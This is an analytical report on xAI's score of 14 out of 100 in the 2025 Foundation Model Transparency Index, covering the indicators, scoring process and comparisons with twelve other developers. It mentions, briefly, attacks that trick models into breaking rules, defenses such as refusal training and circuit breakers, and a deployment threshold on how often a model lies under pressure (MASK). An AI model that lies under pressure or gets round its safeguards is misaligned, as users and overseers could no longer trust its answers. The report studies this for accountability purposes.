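# xAI's Score of 14 out of 100 in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

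## What does the index measure, and how was xAI scored?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much AI companies disclose about the models they build. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT check each company's disclosures against 100 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, and every yes earns one point. In the third edition, published in December 2025, they scored xAI for the first time and gave it 14 points out of 100. Midjourney, which makes image-generation software, got the same score, and the other eleven companies scored higher.

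Elon Musk's company xAI was founded in 2023 and makes the chatbot Grok. The researchers scored it on Grok 3, which came out in early 2025. Grok 3 is a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many uses. xAI offered it to paying subscribers of the social network X and on its own website, and promised access through an API, which lets other companies' software send queries to the model. It did not release the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. The rocket company SpaceX now owns xAI, according to the research group Epoch AI, whose *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) calls the developer SpaceXAI.

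### The index and its three editions

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), part of the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), leads the index. The index scores companies because most measurement in AI focuses on the technology. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue that tests of what models can do or what harm they could cause leave out the organizations whose decisions shape the models. They want outsiders to have enough information to hold those organizations accountable, and hope a public ranking will push companies to disclose more. Rishi Bommasani, who leads the project, expressed the same hope about the first results in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

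Five outside advisers, including the economist Daron Acemoglu and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, help decide how the team measures transparency and presents the scores, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The center and its parent institute have partnerships with Google and IBM, two of the companies scored. IBM had the highest 2025 score, at 95 points. Wan and colleagues declare these ties and state that they did not affect the results. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, which the team says was after the scores were final. The team declares no ties to xAI.

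For the first edition, in October 2023, the team scored ten companies on the public information it could find. The average score was 37 and the highest was 54. Amazon scored lowest, with 12. That same month, the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert published a critique, *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency* (2023). In 2025, the team thanked him for reviewing that year's questions.

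The second edition, published in May 2024, kept the same 100 indicators but asked companies to write transparency reports addressing them. Of the 19 companies contacted, 14 did so. On average, each disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators, which accounts for much of the rise in the average score to 58.

In 2025 the average fell from 58 to about 41. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), the team's announcement, presents this as a loss of transparency, though the questions, the companies and the way of collecting answers had all changed too. Some of the loss is certainly real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process) but not in 2025. But the two averages come from largely different tests, so they can't be compared directly, and neither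 can Amazon's 12 in 2023 and xAI's 14 in 2025.

### The 100 indicators

The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index sorts its indicators into three domains. Upstream indicators cover the resources used to build a model, model indicators cover its properties and release, and downstream indicators cover its use and effects.

| Domain | Indicators | Subdomains, with the number of indicators in each |
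|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Data acquisition (12), data processing (3), data properties (5), compute (9), methods (3), other resources (2) |
| Model | 30 | Model information (4), model access (4), capabilities (4), risks (5), model mitigations (5), release (8) |
| Downstream | 36 | Usage data (5), impact (7), post-deployment monitoring (7), model behavior policy (4), downstream mitigations (5), acceptable use policy (5), accountability (3) |

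For each indicator, Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report* gives a question, notes on what earns the point, a sample answer and xAI's result. The question for the upstream indicator on data size, for instance, is "Is the size of the data used in building the model disclosed?" To earn the point, a company must state the amount of each type of data to at least one significant figure, counting only the data on which it trained the model. The sample answer is three trillion tokens of text, a million images and 500,000 hours of audio. xAI did not get the point because it had published no figure.

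The indicator on the compute provider is much easier to satisfy. A company earns the point by naming the cloud service it used to train the model or by stating that it owns the machines. xAI got the point because its launch post for Grok 3 names its own Colossus supercomputer. One of the downstream indicators covers the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a user types anything. To earn this point, a company has to publish the full prompt word for word for at least one of its products and explain where it applies. xAI keeps its prompts in a public repository and got this point too.

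The three indicators count equally, even though a company can earn one point by naming its cloud supplier in a few words and must open up its training data to earn some others. xAI's score of 14 is therefore a count of its disclosures and doesn't reflect how much each would tell an outsider.

The score also doesn't measure safety, because many of the indicators give a company the point for disclosing that it does *not* do something. One indicator covers whether the company has promised to take no legal action against researchers who test its model in good faith, and a company can earn the point by stating plainly that it has no such policy. A company can also earn the point for risk thresholds (levels of danger at which it would delay or cancel a release) by saying that it uses none. In principle, a careless company that fully described its practices could outscore a careful one that published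 nothing. A few points do depend on what a company does. For example, it must release its model's weights to earn the point for open weights.

The 2025 edition was the first to change the questions. Of the 100 indicators, 55 are new and 9 are the same as before. The team made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging old ones. Several became stricter because the team had awarded points in earlier years for useless statements, such as that a language model is capable of "text generation". The old indicator on capabilities accepted any clear description of several of them. The new one requires a list of the capabilities that the company specifically worked on in post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer shapes how a finished base model behaves. xAI's launch post praises Grok 3's reasoning, mathematics and coding, which would probably have met the old requirement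 but does not meet the new one.

The team also raised the standard for reproducible evaluations, so a company now has to release its code and prompts to get credit. It relaxed other requirements. Companies now have to disclose only the five largest training data sources of each kind, rather than every source, and on some questions a company that lacks a figure can still earn the point by explaining that another party, such as its cloud supplier, holds it. New questions cover topics that had become more important since 2023, including training data generated by other AI models, whistleblower protections and the company's organization chart.

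### How the team scored xAI

In late April 2025 the team asked 23 companies whether they would write transparency reports. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. These companies had four weeks to answer all 100 questions, and could ask for up to two more weeks. xAI did not write a report. Wan and colleagues name two companies that never replied and seven that declined, but they do not list xAI in either group or state whether it declined or never replied.

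Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined, and they received no score. But the team scored six companies that had sent no report, because it considered them too significant to leave out. It picked xAI and Anthropic for their position at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Midjourney for image models and Mistral for Europe. xAI's joint last place is therefore among the thirteen companies scored, and the ranking does not show how the others would have done.

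The index judges each company on one flagship model, which the team selects based on the resources spent on it, its capabilities and its social impact. Companies that wrote reports chose theirs in consultation with the team, as of May 2025. The team chose Grok 3 for xAI.

Over the next two months the researchers wrote xAI's report themselves, one of six that the team prepared (Stanford CRFM, 2025). As in 2023, they systematically searched each company's website, code repositories, technical papers, model cards (documents in which developers describe a model and its test results) and regulatory filings. They excluded press coverage, even when it was reliable, because the company might never have confirmed it. For xAI, they found the Grok 3 launch post, the developer documentation, the terms of service, the privacy policy and a February 2025 draft of the company's risk management framework,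 which describes the severe risks xAI tests for and what it does about them.

Nine answers in the finished report cite web addresses for Grok 4 or Grok 5 where Grok 3 seems to be meant. The number rises from one row to the next, apparently because a spreadsheet filled in the cells automatically. All nine answers scored zero, but the error probably didn't lose xAI any points. For eight of them the team had found no information to cite, and in the ninth it quoted the correct Grok 3 page in the text.

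To check for information its manual searches had missed, the team built an AI agent on Anthropic's Claude 4 model and had it search independently for information on the same six companies. The agent could search only each company's own sites, run up to ten searches per indicator, and read PDFs in full. For xAI, it found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed information they had found on four. Eight of the 13 were downstream indicators, for which disclosures tend to be scattered across many pages.

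The team merged the two sets of findings. People decided which of the agent's findings were relevant, because the agent often returned text that only appeared to answer the question, and people set all the scores. This human judgment matters for fairness as well as accuracy, since Anthropic was one of the companies assessed. The agent's search must have made xAI's report more complete than a manual search alone would have. But the researchers alone had overlooked something on 13 of the 100 questions, which suggests that both searches could have missed a disclosure.

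Scoring took place in July and August. Two members of the team scored every indicator separately, then discussed the cases where they differed. Across all thirteen companies they disagreed on 138 of 1,300 scores, an agreement rate of 89.4%, compared with about 85% in each earlier edition. The 89.4% rate is far above chance, since two people who each gave points at random to 41% of the indicators would agree about 52% of the time (0.41² + 0.59²). For a company with 14 points, chance agreement would be about 76% (0.14² + 0.86²), because both people would give zero on most indicators. A separate rate for xAI would be more informative here, but Wan and colleagues don't report one.

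The team then sent every company its draft scores and gave them a week for a first reply. This gave xAI, which had not written a report, a second chance to add information. On average, companies corrected or added to their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points.

Little has been published about what xAI did with that chance, and Wan and colleagues record no reply from the company to its score. They name Anthropic and DeepSeek as the companies that engaged at this stage without having written a report, and do not name xAI. In their acknowledgments, however, they thank two people at xAI, Dan Hendrycks, who has advised the company on safety, and Yuhuai Wu, one of its co-founders, for their "engagement with our effort". The same list includes six people from Mistral, which also wrote no report, and nobody from DeepSeek, so it does not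 show when a company was in touch or about what.

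## Which disclosures earned xAI its 14 points, and which did it miss?

xAI earned 1 of the 34 upstream points, 5 of the 30 model points and 8 of the 36 downstream points. Many of them reward information that customers need anyway, such as the terms of service, the minimum age and the list of forbidden uses. xAI earned nothing for describing its training data or for testing Grok 3's risks.

| Domain | Subdomain | Points | Indicators earned |
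|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | Compute | 1 of 9 | Compute provider |
| Upstream | Data acquisition, data processing, data properties, methods, other resources | 0 of 25 | None |
| Model | Capabilities | 1 of 4 | Capabilities evaluation |
| Model | Release | 4 of 8 | Change log; roadmap; top distribution channels; terms of use |
| Model | Model information, model access, risks, model mitigations | 0 of 18 | None |
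| Downstream | Model behavior policy | 3 of 4 | Model response characteristics; system prompt; intermediate tokens |
| Downstream | Downstream mitigations | 2 of 5 | Internal product and service mitigations; enterprise mitigations |
| Downstream | Acceptable use policy | 3 of 5 | Permitted and prohibited users; permitted, restricted and prohibited uses; enforcement process |
| Downstream | Usage data, impact, post-deployment monitoring, accountability | 0 of 22 | None |

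Wan and colleagues chart each company's percentage score in 15 of the 19 subdomains. xAI scored above zero in six of them, and its percentages work out to one of the nine indicators for compute, one of four for capabilities, four of eight for release, three of four for model behavior policy, three of five for acceptable use and two of five for downstream mitigations. These account for all 14 points, so xAI earned none in the four subdomains missing from the chart (data processing, methods, other resources and accountability). The individual scores in Stanford CRFM's report on xAI give the same total.

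### The points xAI earned

Five of the 14 points are based on xAI's post launching Grok 3. One is for the compute provider, which nine of the thirteen companies disclosed. Another is for capabilities evaluation, because xAI gave Grok 3's results on public tests such as GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and on AIME, a mathematics competition. Every company except Midjourney got that point. xAI got the roadmap point for promising frequent updates over the following months and new features for business customers. It got the point for intermediate tokens, the text a model generates before its final answer, because users could press a button to read Grok 3's reasoning.

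The fifth point, for distribution channels, looks generous. A company is supposed to disclose its five main channels, but the team gave xAI the point for disclosing one, its API for businesses. The team gave xAI no point on a later indicator about usage data, partly because the team could not tell what Grok 3's top five channels were.

Seven more points come from xAI's legal, help and developer pages. xAI published release notes and terms of service. Its developer documentation described Grok as "maximally truth-seeking", which was enough to earn the point for disclosing how a company wants its model to respond. xAI set a minimum age of 13 and required a parent's permission for users up to 17. Its acceptable use policy bans uses such as developing bioweapons, and xAI disclosed that it enforces its rules with automated classifiers and some human review. For business customers, it described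 privacy-law terms, single sign-on and a 90-day record of account activity.

The other two points are for the public system prompts and for defenses against attacks on xAI's own products. The team gave the second point based on the draft risk management framework.

xAI earned four of its 14 points for disclosures that all thirteen companies made: the change log, the terms of use, the permitted users and the permitted uses. Companies have their own reasons to publish these. Wan and colleagues point out that terms of use help a developer defend itself in court, and that change logs make a model easier for other companies to build on.

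### Training data, compute and cost

xAI scored zero on all 20 indicators that cover training data. For 18 of them, the team found no information. The other two concern data from a company's own products. In its privacy policy, xAI reserves the right to use people's prompts and Grok's answers to develop and improve the service, but it does not identify the products that supplied training data for Grok 3. A reader therefore can't tell whether the model was trained on posts on X or earlier conversations with Grok.

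The team also could not find the name of xAI's web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, or instructions for website owners who want to block it. The team found nothing on which publishers xAI pays for data, who writes or labels training examples, what those workers earn, or which AI models generated synthetic data. It also found nothing on which languages the data contains or what material xAI filtered out.

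Many competitors disclose little more about their data. Eight of the thirteen companies scored zero on the five data-properties indicators, which cover the data's size, languages, subject areas, outside access and replicability. Only IBM named its licensed sources. A general description may earn nothing. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI zero for its acquisition methods, although OpenAI lists public internet data, data from partners, and data from users and human trainers. Still, xAI scored 0 of 12 on data acquisition as a whole, as did Midjourney and Mistral, while the average company earned 31% of these points.

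xAI wrote in its launch post that it had trained Grok 3 with ten times the compute of previous state-of-the-art models, but the compute indicator requires the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic steps in training, to one significant figure. xAI came closer on hardware. Its page about the Colossus supercomputer listed 200,000 graphics processors in late May 2025, but the team could not tell whether xAI had used all of them for Grok 3.

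The missing compute figure also makes the environmental impact of training hard to estimate. Stanford CRFM's sample answers describe an imaginary model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs on chips that perform 3.74 × 10²¹ FLOPs per megawatt-hour, so training it would use about 13,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. At 0.375 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, that would emit about 5,000 tons, and at 1.8 million liters of water per 1,000 megawatt-hours, it would use about 24 million liters. Outsiders could make the same rough calculation for Grok 3 if they knew its compute and hardware. xAI and nine other companies disclosed nothing about energy, carbon or water.

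xAI didn't disclose what its model cost to build. Only IBM and Writer did, with IBM estimating $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model, including $4 million for data processing. xAI also gave no organization chart or breakdown of compute by team, so readers can't see what share of its resources went to safety. xAI said in its launch post that it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, to improve Grok 3's reasoning. But to earn the point for model stages, it needed to describe every stage of training, as about half the companies did.

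### The model, its risks and outside testing

xAI disclosed that Grok 3 takes in text and produces text. It did not disclose the model's size, components or architecture, or whether it had derived Grok 3 from another model. This is a common gap among large developers, since Amazon, Google and OpenAI also scored zero on all four model information indicators.

xAI published no procedure for outside researchers to request free use of its API, though five companies did. It also did not list the agent protocols that Grok 3 supports, which are the standards AI agents use to exchange messages with other software. Nine companies earned that point, some just by naming the protocols.

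xAI earned a point for reporting benchmark results, but those results are hard to check. xAI did not release the code and prompts it used, so others can't repeat its tests exactly. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts for their capability tests. xAI also did not disclose train-test overlap, the share of test questions that also appear in the training data. A model trained on the test questions may score well by reproducing memorized answers. No company adequately disclosed this overlap.

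xAI published no comparable test results on Grok 3's risks. Just four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published risk results when they released their models. Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason: good capability results help to sell a model, whereas risk results could expose a company to lawsuits.

A reader also can't tell whether anyone outside xAI tested Grok 3 before its release. In the draft framework, xAI promised to have internal and "qualified external red teams" attack Grok's safeguards, but it named no testers and disclosed no terms or payments. It left the choice of risk thresholds to a later version. The draft does cover chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, but the Index team gave no point for listing them because xAI intended the draft to apply only to future models.

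xAI scored zero on all five model mitigation indicators. These cover what a developer did in post-training to make its model less dangerous, which risk each measure addresses, and how test results changed. They also cover the release of code to repeat those tests and the measures that protect the model's weights from theft. xAI described its general cybersecurity and its protection of user data, but nothing specific to the weights. Eight companies described such protections, including Anthropic and Google, which withhold other information on security grounds.

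xAI lost its other release points by leaving out the full sequence of release stages, its policy for naming and retiring versions, and the numerical precision at which it runs Grok 3 for customers. Lower precision makes a model cheaper to run but can reduce the quality of its answers.

### Use, incidents and accountability

xAI scored zero on all 12 indicators in the usage data and impact subdomains. It published no figures for how many people use Grok 3, where they live, what they use it for, or how much of the use comes from businesses. It did not name its largest business customers or government contracts. Wan and colleagues found no company that gave detailed statistics on the amount of usage.

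xAI came closer to earning points on two other indicators. It listed X, its mobile apps and its API among the places where people could use Grok, but the researchers could not tell whether the list was complete. It also promised to delete conversations within 30 days of a user's request, with exceptions for legal, compliance and safety reasons, but did not explain how a deletion would affect data already used for training. The researchers found the same omission at Alibaba, Amazon, Google and Meta.

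xAI had a bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting security flaws, but the program's page listed no AI models among the products covered. The company also gave an email address for reporting vulnerabilities, without saying what would happen after a report. It promised to notify business customers of data incidents within 48 hours, but did not say whether or when it would make the results public. The team found no procedure for reporting misuse, such as someone using Grok in a cyberattack.

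xAI disclosed only part of what the whistleblower protection indicator requires. In the draft framework, it promised that employees could report concerns anonymously without retaliation, but it did not explain how it investigates reports or whether anyone outside the company oversees the process. xAI also disclosed no body that reviews a model before release and no list of its commitments to governments.

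xAI published rules for Grok's users but no clear limits on Grok itself. In its help pages it warned parents that some features could produce coarse language, sexual situations or violence, without specifying anything that Grok must never produce. It also gave no method for detecting text written by Grok, no safety guidance for developers who build on the model, and no count of the times it had enforced its acceptable use policy. And it did not explain whether its rules differ between regions.

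### How common are xAI's gaps?

xAI's competitors routinely make some of the disclosures it missed, while others are rare or made by no company. The counts below come from Wan and colleagues.

| Disclosure that xAI missed | Companies that earned the point, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Risks considered in development; supported agent protocols | 9 each |
| Post-training mitigations; protection of model weights | 8 each |
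| Capabilities targeted in post-training; models it derives from; release stages; risk thresholds | 7 each |
| Data size; open weights; researcher credits; contracted risk evaluators | 5 each |
| Results of risk tests | 4 |
| Effect of mitigations; organization chart | 3 each |
| Training compute; model cost | 2 each |
| Licensed data sources; training code; reproducible risk tests | 1 each |
| Train-test overlap; reproducible tests of mitigations | 0 each |

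The first three rows are the strongest evidence of a problem particular to xAI, because most of the companies made these disclosures. A list of risks or supported protocols also reveals much less than the contents of a training set.

Under the scoring notes in Stanford CRFM's report, a company can also earn points on some indicators by stating that it does not use a given practice. xAI could have earned more than 20 of its 86 missing points this way, if such statements were true. Its zeros on these indicators therefore show only that it did not say whether it used those practices.

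### Did xAI really share "no information" about data, risks and mitigations?

Stanford HAI wrote in its announcement of the results that xAI and Midjourney "share no information" about their training data, the risks of their models or how they reduce those risks. This is nearly right about xAI's training data, since xAI published only general terms about its use of customers' content. It is also fair about Grok 3's risks, although xAI had published a draft describing risks it would consider for later models.

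The sentence is too strong about mitigations, because the same team gave xAI two points for them. The point for enterprise mitigations is weak evidence against the sentence, since privacy terms and account controls protect a customer's data more than they limit harm from Grok. The more relevant point is for defenses in xAI's own products against adversarial attacks, in which people try to trick a model into breaking its rules. xAI listed refusal training, input and output filters, and "circuit breakers", which interrupt the internal activity that leads a model to give hazardous answers.

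But the team treated that list inconsistently. It quoted the same three measures under the indicator for post-training mitigations and gave no point, because xAI intended the framework only for future models. That objection applies equally to the indicator for product defenses, which did earn a point. The team had some reason to score the two differently, because for product defenses it also quoted xAI's present-tense statement that it trains Grok to refuse requests for help with highly harmful misuse. That statement comes from the same draft, though, so it is also limited to future models.

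If the team had excluded the framework from both, xAI would have scored 13 and been alone in last place. If the team had accepted the framework as a description of Grok 3, xAI could have earned the points for listing risks and mitigations and reached 16, two more than Midjourney. Sixteen is generous, because both indicators require a complete list and xAI presented its safeguards as examples that it "may potentially utilize". Even on the strictest reading, xAI would keep its point for enterprise mitigations. It would be more accurate to say that xAI disclosed almost nothing about how it had made Grok 3 itself safer.

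## How did xAI compare with the other twelve companies?

xAI scored 27 points below the average of 40.69 and 81 below IBM. Mistral, the next company up, had 18. The table below gives every score, along with three facts that may have affected it: who wrote the company's transparency report, whether the company released its flagship model's weights, and whom it serves. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists who wrote each report. Wan and colleagues classed a company with an API but no mobile app as serving businesses, a company with an app but no API as serving consumers, and a company with both as serving both.

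| Company | Flagship model | Score | Report written by | Weights released | Serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Company | Yes | Businesses |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Company | No | Businesses |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | 66 | Company | Yes | Businesses |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Index team | No | Both |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Company | No | Both |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Company | No | Businesses |
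| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Company | No | Both |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Index team | Yes | Both |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Company | Yes | Consumers |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Index team | Yes | Both |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | Index team | No | Both |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | Index team | No | Consumers |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Index team | No | Both |

In one passage Wan and colleagues give Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28, but their published average works only with 46 and 31.

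Of the 37 company scores published over the three editions, only Amazon's 12 in 2023 was lower than the 14 that xAI and Midjourney received. Amazon moved out of last place within a year, scoring 41 in 2024. The questions were the same, but Amazon wrote its own report that year. It scored 39 in 2025.

xAI's shortfall was spread almost evenly across the three domains. The average company earned 9.2 upstream points, 13.8 model points and 17.8 downstream points, and xAI was 8.2, 8.8 and 9.8 points below those averages. It had the joint lowest score in the model domain, again with Midjourney.

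xAI was not last everywhere, though. In the six downstream subdomains that Wan and colleagues chart, xAI earned 8 points, Alibaba 7 and DeepSeek 6. The two Chinese companies finished well ahead overall because they disclosed more about their models and how they built them. Each earned three of the four model information points, and DeepSeek also earned four of the nine for compute.

### Did xAI disclose the same things as other companies?

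Two companies can reach the same total score through different disclosures. Wan and colleagues compare companies using the simple matching coefficient, the share of the 100 indicators on which two companies got the same result. Indicators that both companies missed count as matches, as do those that both earned.

Together with the two totals, this measure gives the number of points that a pair of companies has in common. Suppose the companies have *a* and *b* points, of which they share *s*. They then differ on (*a* − *s*) + (*b* − *s*) indicators. If they agree on *m* of the 100, they differ on 100 − *m*, so:

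*s* = (*a* + *b* + *m* − 100) / 2

xAI and Midjourney agree on 88 indicators, so they share (14 + 14 + 88 − 100) / 2 = 8 points, and each has 6 that the other lacks. Four of the 8 are the disclosures that all thirteen companies made. The figure of 88 makes the two companies look more alike than they are, because any two companies with 14 points each must agree on at least 72 indicators. Midjourney earned three points for usage data and impact, where xAI earned none. xAI got points for naming its compute provider and publishing capability results, and Midjourney did neither.

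xAI and IBM agree on only 19 indicators, but the same formula gives (14 + 95 + 19 − 100) / 2 = 14 shared points. IBM therefore earned every point that xAI did, plus 81 more. Low agreement in this case reflects the distance between the totals, and 19 is in fact the highest agreement possible for companies with 14 and 95 points.

Most of the other companies also made most of the disclosures that earned xAI its 14 points. AI21 Labs, Amazon and Google each earned 13 of those points. Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Writer each earned 12, Meta 10, OpenAI 9 and Mistral 8.

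### xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic are useful comparisons because they compete directly with xAI and also disclose little about how they build their models. They differ from xAI mainly in what they publish about risks and safeguards. The counts below are calculated from percentages charted by Wan and colleagues.

| Subdomain | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data acquisition (12) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
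| Data properties (5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compute (9) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Risks (5) | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Model mitigations (5) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Post-deployment monitoring (7) | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Downstream mitigations (5) | 2 | 5 | 5 |

xAI did slightly better than both rivals on compute because it named its supercomputer. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. The last four rows account for 15 of the 21 points between xAI and OpenAI, and for 14 of the 32 between xAI and Anthropic.

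Companies often say they withhold information about data and compute to protect trade secrets. Google told the index team that its compute figures, combined with details of its architecture and training data, could help competitors work out its approach. Anthropic's report describes the missing information as proprietary on 27 indicators. Trade secrecy might also explain xAI's low upstream score, but it is a weaker explanation for missing information about risks and mitigations, because OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed this information while keeping their training data and compute largely secret. Both published risk results, named the outside parties they had contracted to test their models, and reported how well their mitigations worked.

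xAI was not the only company with little to show on these subjects. Alibaba and Midjourney also earned none of the ten points for risks and model mitigations, and Meta and Mistral earned one each. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit for AI safety and security, as do Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The five members scored between 31 and 46. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a very high one. xAI, a frontier developer but not a member, doesn't fit that pattern, since it scored 17 points below the lowest-scoring member.

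### How much did it matter who wrote the report?

The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54 points, and the six that did not averaged 25. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. A company writing a report can release information the team could never have found, such as its organization chart. Companies that decline to write one may also be more secretive in general.

There is good evidence that writing a report raises a company's score. In 2024, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer got roughly half of their points from information they published for the first time in their reports.

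Not writing a report should lower a company's score most on upstream indicators, because companies rarely publish details of their data and compute elsewhere. On 59% of upstream indicators (about 20), only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. The same was true of 17% of model indicators (about 5) and 22% of downstream indicators (about 8). xAI and the other five companies without reports therefore earned nothing on about 33 indicators.

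However, these 33 indicators overstate the effect of the reports. One of them is the release of training code, for which only IBM earned the point, and any code IBM had released publicly would have been available to the team without a report. Some of the 33 therefore reflect the practices of IBM and a few other companies, regardless of who documents them.

Companies without reports earned about a quarter as many upstream points on average as companies with them, 57% as many model points and 51% as many downstream points. (Wan and colleagues describe these percentages as shares of the indicators, but they match the published averages only as ratios between the two groups.) Combined with the domain averages, they imply the following scores:

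| Domain | Average with own report | Average without | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 14 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Model | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| Downstream | 23 | 12 | 8 |

xAI was below the average for companies without reports in every domain. The lack of a report can't account for that part of its shortfall, since none of those companies had written one.

Wan and colleagues tested whether the companies without reports were less open to begin with. They compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something public: training code, open weights, a change log, terms of use, visible intermediate tokens and documentation for responsible use. A company can't earn these points by describing its practices privately to the team. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, the others averaged 3.5, and xAI earned 3.

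The difference between the two groups is larger when the change log and terms of use are excluded, since all thirteen companies earned those points. On the remaining four indicators, companies with reports averaged 2.6 points, those without averaged 1.5, and xAI earned one. Even on public material, then, the companies without reports earned only 58% as many points as the others, compared with 46% over the whole index. This suggests that they disclosed less in general. However, four indicators are too few for a precise estimate, and whether a company releases open weights depends as much on its business strategy as on its willingness to share information.

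Anthropic scored 46 without writing a report, so a company could do fairly well without one. But Anthropic engaged extensively with the team over its draft score, which may have raised its final score much as a report would have.

Anthropic and Mistral both wrote reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and their scores fell by very different amounts. Anthropic lost 5 points and Mistral lost 37, including all 15 of its upstream points. The questions had changed for both companies, and Mistral had also switched from a flagship model with open weights to a closed one.

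### Why can't the ranking separate the causes?

All four companies that serve only businesses wrote their own reports, and three of them took the top three places. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers demand more information because they take on some of the risk by building a model into their own products. IBM advertises its models' security and governance to such customers. If customers' demands do lead companies to disclose more, they explain part of the 29-point gap between companies with and without reports. Amazon, the fourth company, scored 39, which suggests that serving businesses isn't enough by itself to produce a high score.

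It is fairer to compare xAI with the other companies that serve both businesses and consumers. In this group, Google and OpenAI wrote reports and averaged 38, while Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not and averaged about 27. This comparison narrows the gap between companies that wrote reports and those that didn't from 29 points to 11, but it includes only seven companies.

xAI's likely position with a report depends heavily on which gap is used. Adding 29 points would give it 43 and fifth place, ahead of Google. Adding 11 would give it 25 and eleventh place, just behind Alibaba. Neither figure is a forecast, because xAI might have left most of the answers blank. They do show that its exact rank says little about how open it would have been if it had taken part.

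The team found less public information from xAI than from most other companies that had not written reports. It found more from Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral, and the same amount from Midjourney.

Stanford HAI attributes the differences among all thirteen companies mainly to how much each one chooses to prioritize transparency, rather than to industry-wide incentives. The scores offer some support for this. In each of the three upstream subdomains that Wan and colleagues chart, at least one company earned every point and at least one earned none. Full disclosure is evidently possible for some developers, but a frontier developer may have more to lose from it than IBM does. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose the least about compute for the models thought to have used the most. It is hard to separate a company's choice from its incentives when the companies with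 the most to protect are also the most secretive.

Only Anthropic and Mistral match xAI on all three facts in the first table. Both kept their flagship models' weights closed, served businesses and consumers, and left the team to prepare their reports. Anthropic scored 46 and Mistral scored 18, both above xAI's 14. Because Anthropic and Mistral share these three facts, the 28-point gap between them must come from something else, such as the effort each company put into answering the team or how much it had already published. Three companies are too few to show which of these mattered most for xAI.

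## What did the result say about xAI's own documents, and what has it published since?

xAI published a draft risk policy in February 2025, months before the team collected its evidence. It still scored zero on risk thresholds and on all five indicators about Grok 3's risks. These zeros are mostly fair, because the draft had placeholders where the thresholds should have been and did not apply to Grok 3. xAI published real thresholds on August 20, 2025, after the team's search but before the scores were final. It has since disclosed much more about its newer models, though it left the thresholds out of its June 2026 framework.

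### Why did the draft framework earn nothing for risk thresholds?

xAI (2025) first posted the draft in a file dated February 10, and the team relied on a second file dated February 20. In that second file, xAI (2025) listed six tests of dangerous biological knowledge or hacking skill and gave each a threshold of "X%", followed by an example. For the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work with viruses, the example was 15%. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on this test, and the best language models of January 2025 scored 35.4%. xAI wrote that its safeguards would be adequate only if Grok stayed within the thresholds, so a limit of 15% would have been demanding. But it never committed to that figure.

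To earn the point, a company must disclose which harmful outcomes it scores, roughly how it computes the scores, and what result would lead it to block, delay or change a release. The draft gave some idea of the outcomes and the scoring but set no limit that could stop a release. The zero was therefore correct when the team gathered its evidence in May and June 2025.

xAI had promised an updated version within three months but took six. In the final framework, dated August 20, xAI (2025) set two conditions for deploying a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI developed with the biosecurity organization SecureBio. It must also be dishonest on fewer than half the questions in MASK, a test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions. These conditions would probably have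 met the indicator's requirements.

Companies replied to their draft scores in August and September, so xAI could probably have pointed the team to the new framework, but the finished transparency report from Stanford CRFM cites only the February draft. The team might have refused the point even if it had seen the new framework, because the thresholds appeared six months after Grok 3 and could not have affected its release. If the team had accepted the thresholds, xAI would have scored 15.

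xAI had limited the draft to "future models not currently in development" and had published no risk test results for Grok 3, so timing doesn't explain its scores of zero on risks.

The draft also excluded Grok 4. In a later disclosure, xAI (2025) said that training began in about September 2024 for both Grok 3 and Grok 4. The first model on its list to begin training after the draft was Grok 4.1, in about May 2025. xAI released that model in November, after the final framework had replaced the draft, so the draft never governed the release of any model on the list.

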